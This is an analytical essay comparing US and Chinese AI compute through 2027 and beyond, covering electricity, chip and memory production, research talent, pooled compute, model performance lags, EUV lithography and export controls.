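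China's extra electricity cannot make up for its shortage of chips. Huawei would need 1.9 million Ascend 910Cs, using about 3.1 gigawatts of IT power, to match Colossus 2's latest compute. China could probably supply the power, but Huawei had sold only 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026. A single data centre with all of them would have less than half of Colossus 2's compute.

Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 per cent of the racks at Horinger contain chips, based on a reported rate for the surrounding district. That would leave roughly 70 of the 286 megawatts in the four completed buildings unused, and building another power plant nearby would not fill the empty racks.

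Cheap power can help China slightly. Chinese companies can keep old chips running for longer, use inefficient systems that would be too expensive elsewhere, and install new chips without waiting for a grid connection. But the two countries' total compute would change substantially only if American companies lacked the power to run many of their chips, and Chinese companies could get enough chips to take advantage of that shortage.

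### What the power gap could mean after 2027

American electricity problems could become more serious in 2028, when Texas expects a shortage and projects held up by the pause would otherwise have opened. Companies may then put more of their new chips in the large Gulf and Asian sites due to open between 2028 and 2030. That would lower the share of compute located in the United States, but not necessarily the share that American companies own.

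China will not benefit fully while chips remain its main constraint. Assuming Huawei relies on Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. It also expects Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period. Huawei could therefore have many more chips in 2028 than in 2026 and still be far behind Nvidia in total compute.

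If China eventually made enough chips, it would need a great deal of electricity to use them. The United States may receive 58.5 million H100e in 2027, which would take 46 gigawatts to run. Running the same amount of compute in China would take about 160 gigawatts at the efficiency of Horinger's current chips, and more than 270 gigawatts at the efficiency of the chips in Horinger's next building. Adding that much reliable power for AI every year would be difficult even for China, so its electricity advantage will be worth much more if its chips become more efficient.

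The AI Futures Project expected conditions in the 2030s to favour China, partly for this reason. Before then, American companies have several years to build power plants and transmission lines, and China has the same time to improve its chips. Neither country is likely to solve its main problem by the end of 2027, but an electricity shortage would have to be much worse than current evidence suggests to end the United States' majority by then.

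## Whether talent or pooled compute can make up for fewer chips

China will have far less compute than the United States through 2027, but it could still keep up in AI if it used its chips better. Its researchers might find methods that get more out of each chip, or its government might gather scattered chips into one project. Either could make China's smaller share of AI compute matter less without changing that share.

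### The AI Futures Project's arguments about talent

China has about four times as many people as the United States and graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project therefore accepted, for the sake of argument, that China might eventually have two to four times as much AI talent, but it gave three reasons why this would not make up for a shortage of compute.

Research methods leak between companies, which learn from each other's papers, from querying rival models and from the researchers they hire away. The group thinks this is why the leading companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Governments could tighten security, but many researchers would quit if they had to work on an isolated base without phones. Leaks make it hard for China to build a lasting lead in methods, but they also let it copy American methods.

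The group also thought the United States was probably ahead in methods. DeepSeek was first reported to have trained its R1 model for $6 million, but later analysis put the real cost at about $1.6 billion. The two figures probably measure different things, since one training run costs far less than the chips and experiments behind it. DeepSeek had also bought many of its chips just before the controls took effect.

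Later data makes this argument look weaker. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimates how many arithmetic operations it took to train some of the models:

| Model | Country | Released | Training operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 33 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
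| Qwen3 235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 × 10²⁴ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about the same compute to train and came out less than two weeks apart, but Qwen3 scored between five and six points higher. The error ranges overlap slightly, and gpt-oss was not OpenAI's best model. Chinese developers may also have trained on the outputs of American models, which would make their own methods look better than they are. Still, these figures give no evidence that Chinese developers get less out of their training compute than American ones.

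The group's remaining argument, that researchers need compute to test their ideas, has held up better. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of its models. Chinese developers describe the same limit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in Ostrovsky, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, 2026).

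### How 1,000 times the talent becomes 25 times the speed

The AI Futures Project argued that talent achieves little without compute, citing its model of an intelligence explosion. In that model, AI systems that are each as productive as the best human researchers enlarge the pool of research talent 1,000-fold, but research becomes only 25 times as fast because compute stays the same.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, build up the figure in steps:

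| Change | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Every researcher works 30 times as fast | × 7 |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | × 3 |
| All of them are as good as the best | × 2.5 |
| They are near-copies, so they share blind spots | × about 0.5 |
| All four together | × 26 |

The first step rests on a survey of six AI safety researchers. Their median estimate was that they would work at 60 per cent of their normal speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent, because research at the leading companies uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtieth of the compute. Someone who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour's worth of work, so the overall speedup is 30 × 0.22, or about 7.

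The evidence for the other steps is equally thin. The factor of 3 is the forecasters' own estimate, and the factor of 2.5 comes from asking eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The forecasters' 90 per cent range for the total is 8 to 139. They also reached 24 from a separate survey of five people from leading AI companies, but they multiplied those answers by the same 2.5, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A more detailed breakdown gave 417, which they rejected as too high. In December 2025 they warned that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, and they have since replaced the model.

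### What the same figures imply for China

The AI Futures Project wrote that a two- to fourfold talent advantage "barely even registers" on this scale, but it did not calculate the effect. The calculations below are not the group's. They start by assuming a constant elasticity, which means that each 1 per cent of extra talent always speeds up research by the same percentage. The exponent a then has to satisfy

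1,000^a = 25, so a ≈ 0.47

Twice the talent would make research 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent would make it 1.9 times as fast. That is a large advantage for a country with as much compute as its rival. To include compute, suppose that it accounts for the rest of research speed:

speed = talent^0.47 × compute^0.53

In this calculation, American talent, compute and research speed each equal 1. With equal talent and a fifth of the compute, the ratio in the AI Futures Project's forecast, China would do research at 0.42 times the American speed. Four times the talent would raise that to about 0.8, and China would need around six times the talent to match the American speed. At the compute ratio of 16 to 1 that 80,000 Hours estimated for late 2026, four times the talent would bring China only to about 0.43.

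The exponents are open to argument, and other reasonable choices change the answer a good deal:

| Basis for the exponents | Talent | Compute | China's speed, equal talent | Twice the talent | Four times the talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the talent gives 25 times the speed | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Same, but a tenth of the compute gives 40% of the speed | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
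| 30 times as many researchers give 3 times the speed | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI's spending | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The third row is a fairer guide than the second because it isolates the effect of the number of researchers, where China's advantage would mainly be. The second row is the most favourable to China and uses only the forecasters' own estimates, under which four times the talent would fully make up for a fivefold shortage of compute. But the exponent of 0.47 comes from researchers who are faster and better as well as more numerous.

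The last row is based on the group's observation that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. Under the formula, a company gets the most research for its money by dividing its spending in proportion to the exponents. According to Epoch AI, only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, so the ratio for research is closer to three to one. This ratio is rough because not everyone on OpenAI's payroll does research.

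All four rows assume that talent can always replace some compute. If an experiment simply needs a certain number of chips, extra researchers will wait in a queue. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the formula above, higher when one input easily replaces the other and zero when it cannot replace it at all. Keeping the starting weights of 0.47 and 0.53 and giving China a fifth of the compute:

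| Elasticity of substitution | Equal talent | Four times the talent | Unlimited talent | Speed-up from 1,000 times the talent at fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.39 | no limit | about 240 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.81 | no limit | about 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between talent and compute is 0.5, China would stay below two-fifths of the American speed even with unlimited talent, but if it is 2, four times the talent would put China well ahead.

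The last column shows a tension in the AI Futures Project's position. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes sceptics who doubt that AI could rapidly speed up its own development, because research on better methods needs compute for experiments. If compute limits research that tightly, China's talent matters very little, but the intelligence explosion that made 2027 so important to the group would not happen either. If talent easily replaces compute, both the explosion and Chinese catch-up become more likely. The group's figure of 25 lies between these two cases. With that figure, a thousandfold increase in talent would be transformative, but a fourfold increase would not make up for fewer chips, at least on most of the assumptions above.

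### Where AI researchers train and work

China may not have a two- to fourfold advantage in top AI researchers. Ostrovsky cites an analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that China produces far more of these researchers than the United States. But many of them work in America, and the United States also recruits from the rest of the world. However, the share of these researchers who work in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, the last year in the analysis.

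DeepSeek is the best example of what researchers trained in China can do. A Stanford study of the people behind its breakthrough found that more than half had never left China to study or work, and presented this as a challenge to the belief that the United States has a natural lead in talent. DeepSeek shows that China can build a leading team without relying on people who return from American universities, but one company's staff is too little evidence to judge how many such teams China could form.

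The number of AI scholars moving to the United States each year has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and four-fifths of that drop came in the last year, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A new $100,000 fee for skilled workers' visas may discourage more from coming. Chinese researchers also receive 20.6 per cent of the world's AI citations, against 12.6 per cent for Americans, though citations are a poor measure of the unpublished work that goes into leading models.

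These changes will have little effect before 2028. The 89 per cent refers to new arrivals, and most of the researchers who came earlier are still in the country. If immigration losses left American laboratories with 10 per cent fewer researchers at the end of 2027 than they would otherwise have had, their research would be about 5 per cent slower, assuming a talent exponent of 0.47. Training new researchers takes even longer, because a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will probably not finish before 2030. The decline could matter much more in the 2030s.

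### How far behind Chinese models are

If Chinese talent were making up for the missing chips, Chinese models should be close to American ones. In 2026 the best Chinese models were usually four to eight months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tests the two countries' models against each other. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared their hacking skills, in results that Import AI (2026) quotes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports the latest comparison, by Epoch AI.

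| Source | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai | about 6 months |
| AISI, quoted in Import AI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
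| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The strongest are mostly Chinese, so the second row is a reasonable but indirect measure of China's position. The British figures suggest that the gap narrowed, because the lag on hacking tasks had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

CAISI's method is the easiest to check. It treats models like students who sit the same exam and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

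probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then rescales the results so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds, so it should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. The eight-month lag comes from matching V4 with GPT-5, an older American model of similar ability.

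DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with models only two months older. CAISI got a different result largely because it used some tests that developers had not seen:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |

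DeepSeek's V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 on the public tests but falls far behind on the private ones. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, so it is less likely to have picked ones that DeepSeek would do badly on.

Public rankings can therefore make the gap look smaller than it is. The AI Index reports a difference of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The scores were 1,503 and 1,464, but the scale has no natural zero, so a percentage difference means little. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar result from October on another benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. These results are evidence that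 Chinese models are close on everyday questions, but weaker evidence about long or unfamiliar tasks.

Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index but had fallen to ninth by September, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, which accounts for part of the difference.

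K3 was also much weaker in some areas than its overall ranking implied. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest American models at hacking, though better than GLM-5.2. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* similarly judges that Z.ai's next model is probably capable at a narrower range of tasks than its American rivals. Estimating China's lag as a single number of months leaves out these differences between areas.

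### Why the lag is smaller than the compute gap

A lag of several months sounds too short for a country with a fifth or less of its rival's compute. But AI improves so quickly that even a large compute gap corresponds to a fairly short time. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Astral Codex Ten attributes about half of AI's scaling since 2020 to better methods. If methods add another factor of four each year, the leaders' effective compute, meaning chips multiplied by how well developers use them, grows 16-fold a year. A country that uses the same methods on fewer chips is then behind by

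lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(16)

This gives a lag of seven months for a fivefold gap in compute and a year for a 16-fold gap. Seven months is also Epoch AI's average. The formula assumes that new methods reach China immediately and that each country's compute belongs to a single developer. Even so, it explains why a short lag does not show that China has nearly as much compute, or that compute no longer matters.

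If the compute gap is nearer 16-fold than fivefold, the same formula suggests that shared methods alone can't explain why Chinese developers were only four to eight months behind in 2026.

Distillation probably accounts for some of the difference. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher whom Ostrovsky interviewed, expects the gap would be larger without distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. American companies block many hacking requests in their public models, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking.

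Renting chips has also helped Chinese developers. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented chips, and most estimates of China's share of compute leave such chips out. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods and release their models openly, so they can build on one another's work without repeating every experiment.

Distillation and renting compute abroad both became harder in autumn 2026. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and American developers increasingly hide the reasoning their models produce before answering. Zhipu (Z.ai) has reportedly delayed releases because it can get fewer advanced chips. Tom's Hardware says the lag could grow to nine months, but does not explain how it reached that number. If the lag stays near six months through 2027 despite these restrictions, that would be good evidence that Chinese research can make up for more of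 the compute gap than the AI Futures Project expected.

Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence lean towards this view. They credit China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers who have learned to adapt their models to Chinese hardware. Cost comparisons also give the view some support. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven CAISI tests. The differences ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. But prices depend on profit margins as well as efficiency, and GPT-5.4 mini is a small model.

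### Pooling compute in one project

China could also give one developer more compute by pooling the chips it already has. The AI Futures Project assumed in its forecast that China, with 15 per cent of the world's compute, would begin pooling it in 2026 and would soon have 10 per cent of the world's total in a single national project. American compute would stay divided among companies, and the largest American project would have 15 to 20 per cent of the world's total. The group called these assumptions conservative because China would pool most of its compute quickly while the United States would pool hardly any.

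At the end of 2025, the largest American developers were still below the forecast range. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five of them used for research, training and serving customers. The last column compares these estimates with the 16 million H100e that would have been operating, assuming new chips take about three months to install.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Share of working compute |
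|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI alone used about as much compute as all Chinese companies together owned at the time, including smuggled chips. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent of the world's compute.

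Markets are concentrating American compute without any government plan. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry, and they can rent chips from weaker competitors. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. In an example from Epoch AI, if the top two developers start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, they will have 40 per cent in two and a half years.

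OpenAI may still fall short of the forecast's 15 to 20 per cent. Another fourfold increase would give it about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, or roughly 15 per cent of the chips delivered by then. The company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and each H100e uses 0.78 kilowatts including cooling, OpenAI would have about 15 million H100e at the end of 2027, or 12 per cent of the 123 million the world may have by then. The American leader's share is therefore more likely to be 12 to 15 per cent than 20.

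China is much further from its side of the forecast. Ten per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2027 would be about 12.3 million H100e. The compute located in China was at most about 4.8 million at the end of 2026, and should grow by 1.2 to 4.6 million in 2027. Pooling can be compared with OpenAI's 15 million in several ways:

| Pooled in China at the end of 2027 | H100e | Share of the world's compute | Relative to OpenAI |
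|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the compute in China, as the forecast assumed | 4.0–6.3 million | 3–5% | 27–42% |
| All the compute in China | 6.0–9.4 million | 5–8% | 40–63% |
| The forecast's national project | 12.3 million | 10% | 82% |

Even if Beijing took over every AI chip in China, it would have less compute than OpenAI. Adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad could bring the total to nearly 13 million in the most favourable case. But foreign companies own those chips, which are spread across many data centres, and the US rule of November 2026 limits how many one site can offer to Chinese customers.

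Pooling could still help China's best developer more than extra researchers would. Suppose it raised the developer's share of the world's compute from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. With effective compute growing 16-fold a year, that fourfold increase equals six months of progress. This is about the present lag, so a national project might briefly catch up with the best American models if its methods were equally good and its American rivals did not speed up.

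The practical gain from pooling compute would probably be smaller. China's stock mixes Huawei chips, weakened Nvidia chips and smuggled ones, spread over many sites. Programs written for Nvidia's chips do not run on Huawei's without changes. A national project could run separate experiments at separate sites, but it could not easily combine the sites for one large training run. It would also have to take chips from companies that need them to serve customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

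The Chinese developers that release models publicly still compete separately. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all released competing models between April and August 2026, and Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 Chinese language models. Its analyst Robert Lea thinks the industry needs to consolidate because a price war may keep it unprofitable until 2030. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia would concentrate more chips in one company, but its 81,000 H100e is less than 2 per cent of the compute in China. This evidence doesn't rule out a secret government project, which might not release its models.

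If China did start one, the United States could pool its compute too, and it has much more to pool. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together used about a fifth of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, and the five American developers used nearly two-fifths. Any two of the three largest had more compute between them than all the companies in China combined.

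## How long Chinese catch-up would take after 2027

China will probably not match the United States in AI compute before the mid-2030s, whichever way catch-up is measured.

| Sense of catch-up | Earliest plausible date | With slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | about 2034 | early 2040s |
| Annual additions | about 2034 | about 2040 |
| Installed stock | about 2036 | about 2043 |

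These dates assume that China relies on its own factories and that no war interrupts chip supplies. They are rough because they depend on growth rates many years ahead and on machines that nobody in China has built yet. China may also never catch up.

### Memory production to 2030

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output now, so the pace of catch-up to 2030 depends largely on Chinese memory makers. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT uses 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total memory capacity by 2030. If it also raised HBM's share of that capacity from 9 per cent to more than 30 per cent, it could make about ten times as much HBM as at the end of 2026.

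Epoch AI also worked out an optimistic case, in which all Chinese memory makers together process 2 million wafers a month at the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million in some forecasts, and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Nvidia should make nearly 100 million in 2028, so even if its output stopped growing that year, it would make about seven times as much as Huawei in 2030.

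Even this case requires a very large jump, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100e from Chinese HBM in 2028. China's HBM wafers would have to increase five- or sixfold in two years. Most of the remaining growth would come from the Ascend 980, which Epoch AI assumes will do about three times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as the Ascend 960. Huawei has not published the 980's memory capacity. If the chip needs more than the assumed 384 gigabytes, Huawei can make fewer of them.

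Futurum is more hopeful about Chinese memory. It expects China to make HBM4-class memory by 2028, and points out that CXMT's quarterly revenue grew from $160 million in early 2023 to $3.3 billion at the end of 2025. But nearly all of that revenue came from ordinary memory, so its growth is weak evidence of how quickly CXMT can learn to stack dies. Huawei's roadmap implies memory somewhere between HBM4 and the previous generation at the end of 2028.

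### When additions and stock could match

If Huawei made 15 million H100e (the middle of the optimistic range) in 2030 and accounted for three-quarters of Chinese output, China would add 20 million that year. The United States is likely to add 58.5 million in 2027. If its additions then grew by only 25 per cent a year, they would reach about 114 million in 2030, nearly six times China's. The table shows when China would catch up from there.

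| Yearly growth in US additions after 2027 | Yearly growth in Chinese additions after 2030 | Additions match | Stocks match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 2034 | 2036 |
| 50% | 100% | 2038 | 2040 |
| 25% | 50% | 2040 | 2043 |
| 50% | 50% | never | never |

American growth could slow to 25 per cent if EUV machines run short, as the *Europe 2031* forecast expects. It seems less likely that China could keep doubling its output for years after 2030 with older machines. The assumption that China adds 20 million H100e in 2030 is also generous. If it added 5 million instead, both dates in the top row would be three years later.

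The stocks match later because the leader still has the chips it bought before. Suppose both countries add 100 units in the same year. The leader's additions have been growing by 25 per cent a year, which gives it a total of 500. The challenger's have been doubling, so it has only 200:

| | Leader adds | Leader's stock | Challenger adds | Challenger's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions match | 100 | 500 | 100 | 200 |
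| One year later | 125 | 625 | 200 | 400 |
| Two years later | 156 | 781 | 400 | 800 |

The challenger needs two more years to catch up, even though by the end it is adding more than twice as much as the leader. If its growth slowed to 50 per cent once its additions matched the leader's, it would need a little more than three years. If it only kept matching the leader's additions, it would stay 300 units behind until the leader began retiring old chips.

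### How far older machines can go

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the B200, which Nvidia launched in late 2024.

The main reason is that SMIC still has only older, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by about 20 per cent, to 137 million per square millimetre. TSMC plans to introduce 1.6-nanometre-class processes by 2028 and 1.4-nanometre-class processes by 2029, so its density should remain roughly twice SMIC's.

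SMIC could print finer features with still more passes per layer, but this would take more machine time. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that Chinese chipmakers claim to be approaching 3 nanometres this way, although most of their advanced production remains around 7 nanometres. The repeated exposures also put financial pressure on SMIC, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC. Government subsidies can cover the losses but do not add machine time.

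Huawei promises that the Ascend 970 will have four times the performance of the 950. Since the new process provides only a factor of 1.2, Huawei must get the remaining factor of 3.3 mostly by using larger dies or putting more of them in each package. Larger dies would lower SMIC's yields, and one bad connection can ruin an expensive package. TSMC is also enlarging its packages, from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so Nvidia can also fit more silicon in each package, and its silicon is denser.

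### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, its method of splitting a logic circuit between two vertically stacked layers. Hybrid bonding joins the layers by pressing copper pads directly together. The pads can sit much closer together than the solder bumps in ordinary HBM, so signals that would have crossed the chip can take a short vertical path instead.

Huawei reports that its 2026 folded phone chip uses 41 per cent less power and runs at a 13 per cent higher clock speed, but Epoch AI notes that these figures come from two different settings, so a phone cannot have both gains at once.

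AI chips will be much harder to fold than phone chips. A phone chip gives off perhaps 10 watts of heat, while an Ascend gives off hundreds. Stacking also increases the share of chips lost to defects, as it does in memory. At a defect rate that leaves 70 per cent of phone dies working, 49 per cent of two-layer phone stacks would work, but only 12 per cent of two-layer Ascend 950 stacks. Huawei could avoid some of this loss by testing dies before bonding them, but not if it bonds whole wafers, the method Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends on most.

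China has some advantages here. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its memory chips, and export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, earned 45 per cent of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27 per cent in the first half of that year.

Huawei plans its first Ascend chip with folded, or stacked, logic, the 990, for 2030. By 2031 it wants to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process. Its phone-chip roadmap lists 400 million transistors per square millimetre for that year, counting both layers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chip, which will reportedly also stack its logic, to exceed 500 million in 2028. Huawei would therefore be at least three years behind in density even if everything went to plan.

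Huawei would have to make about two years of progress in every year after 2030 to match Nvidia's chips by 2034. Its roadmap shows no progress that fast, so 2034 is optimistic. Matching Nvidia will probably require Chinese EUV machines as well as stacking.

### What a working EUV machine requires

An EUV machine fires a powerful laser at microscopic droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second. The droplets turn into plasma and emit extreme ultraviolet light. Ordinary lenses would absorb this light, so the machine directs it with extremely precise mirrors, which the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. The machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $200 million to $300 million. A chipmaker also needs special masks, protective films and light-sensitive chemicals, all of which have to work together.

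Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The team, which includes former ASML engineers, used parts from older ASML, Nikon and Canon machines. The prototype produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. Beijing wants it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Chinese-made mirrors remain less accurate and consistent than those from Zeiss.

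The light source is also far from ready. In autumn 2026 a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, showed one that produces 15 watts, about 3 per cent of the 500 watts that commercial machines need, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares it with the 11-watt sources in early ASML machines in 2012. That comparison may overstate the Chinese source's power, because Langdao seems to measure light at the plasma, before any is lost on the way to the wafer.

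ASML took 18 years to go from its first demonstration EUV machine in 2001 to commercial production in 2019, according to IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025). If China took as long from its 2025 prototype, it would reach commercial production in 2043. It should be faster, since it knows which design works and has hired people who helped build it. ASML took about seven years to go from 11-watt sources to commercial machines, and the same pace would give China a commercial machine around 2033. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, considers a machine for mass production unlikely within a decade.

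China would also need many EUV machines to change its share of compute. ASML makes about 70 a year, according to the Korea Herald, and *Europe 2031* forecasts that the world will have roughly 700 in 2031. If China started building 20 a year in 2033, it would have 100 at the end of 2037, a seventh of the 2031 world total. China's annual additions of compute are therefore likely to catch up much later than its first successful EUV chip.

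### The published dates side by side

| Source | What would happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | EUV prototype makes working chips | 2028 |
| People close to the project | The same | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Its light source goes on sale | 2029–2031 |
| Huawei | Folded chips match 1.4-nanometre density | 2031 |
| Futurum | Further export controls stop constraining Chinese AI | 2028 |
| Futurum | Chinese software is good enough for training too | 2030 |
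| AI Futures Project, weak enforcement | China makes significant numbers of its own chips | early 2030s |
| AI Futures Project, strong enforcement | China has an independent chip supply | 2035–2040 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei catches up with Nvidia | unlikely by 2030 |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts date different events. Futurum gives 2028 as the year China could withstand a complete cutoff, not the year its chips would match Nvidia's best. The AI Futures Project's dates are also for independence, so China could become independent by the early date and still add far less compute than the United States.

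Futurum's date of 2028 still looks too early. If Huawei's output using Chinese-made memory is around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year, losing access to foreign chips would remove a large part of China's supply. IFP expects American-designed chips to provide about 65 per cent of the compute available to China in 2027, and Chinese factories are unlikely to replace all of that within a year.

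### Whether export controls delay China or hasten its self-reliance

Jensen Huang argues that export controls lead China to build what it can no longer buy. IO+ similarly describes the controls as a catalyst for China's EUV project. The timing fits, since Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018 and the project is part of what Reuters called a six-year national initiative. If ASML could sell EUV machines to China, SMIC would have much less reason to wait for a Chinese one.

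Without export controls, SMIC would have ASML's machines. China would depend more on foreign suppliers but would probably have much more compute. Controls can therefore speed up China's self-reliance while reducing its compute, and evidence of the first effect does not disprove the second.

When chip controls keep Chinese companies from buying from Nvidia, the companies turn to Huawei, which gains revenue and customers who help improve its software. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, though, so extra demand does little to raise its output until SMIC and CXMT expand. Controls on chipmaking machines, by contrast, slow that expansion. Blablová and Rahman find that these controls make it more expensive for China to produce chips on the scale that leading models need.

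McGuire gives the clearest evidence of delay. SMIC has not moved beyond the 7-nanometre level, which Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020, with the A100. McGuire attributes this failure to the controls on chipmaking machines. He also suggests that Huawei's Ascend 950 may be slower than the older 910C because TSMC made the 910C's dies. Futurum is sceptical about the present controls, but thinks a joint ban on DUV machines, certain chemicals and other equipment could delay China's self-sufficiency beyond 2030. It doubts that enough governments would agree to such a ban.

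Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) rejects the idea that controls have made China a serious competitor in chips. It notes that Beijing launched its main chip subsidies years before the controls. It also cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said that access to American chips mattered enormously and would not slow China's own efforts. If he is right, banning those chips does little to speed up Chinese production, but he had an obvious interest in being allowed to buy them.

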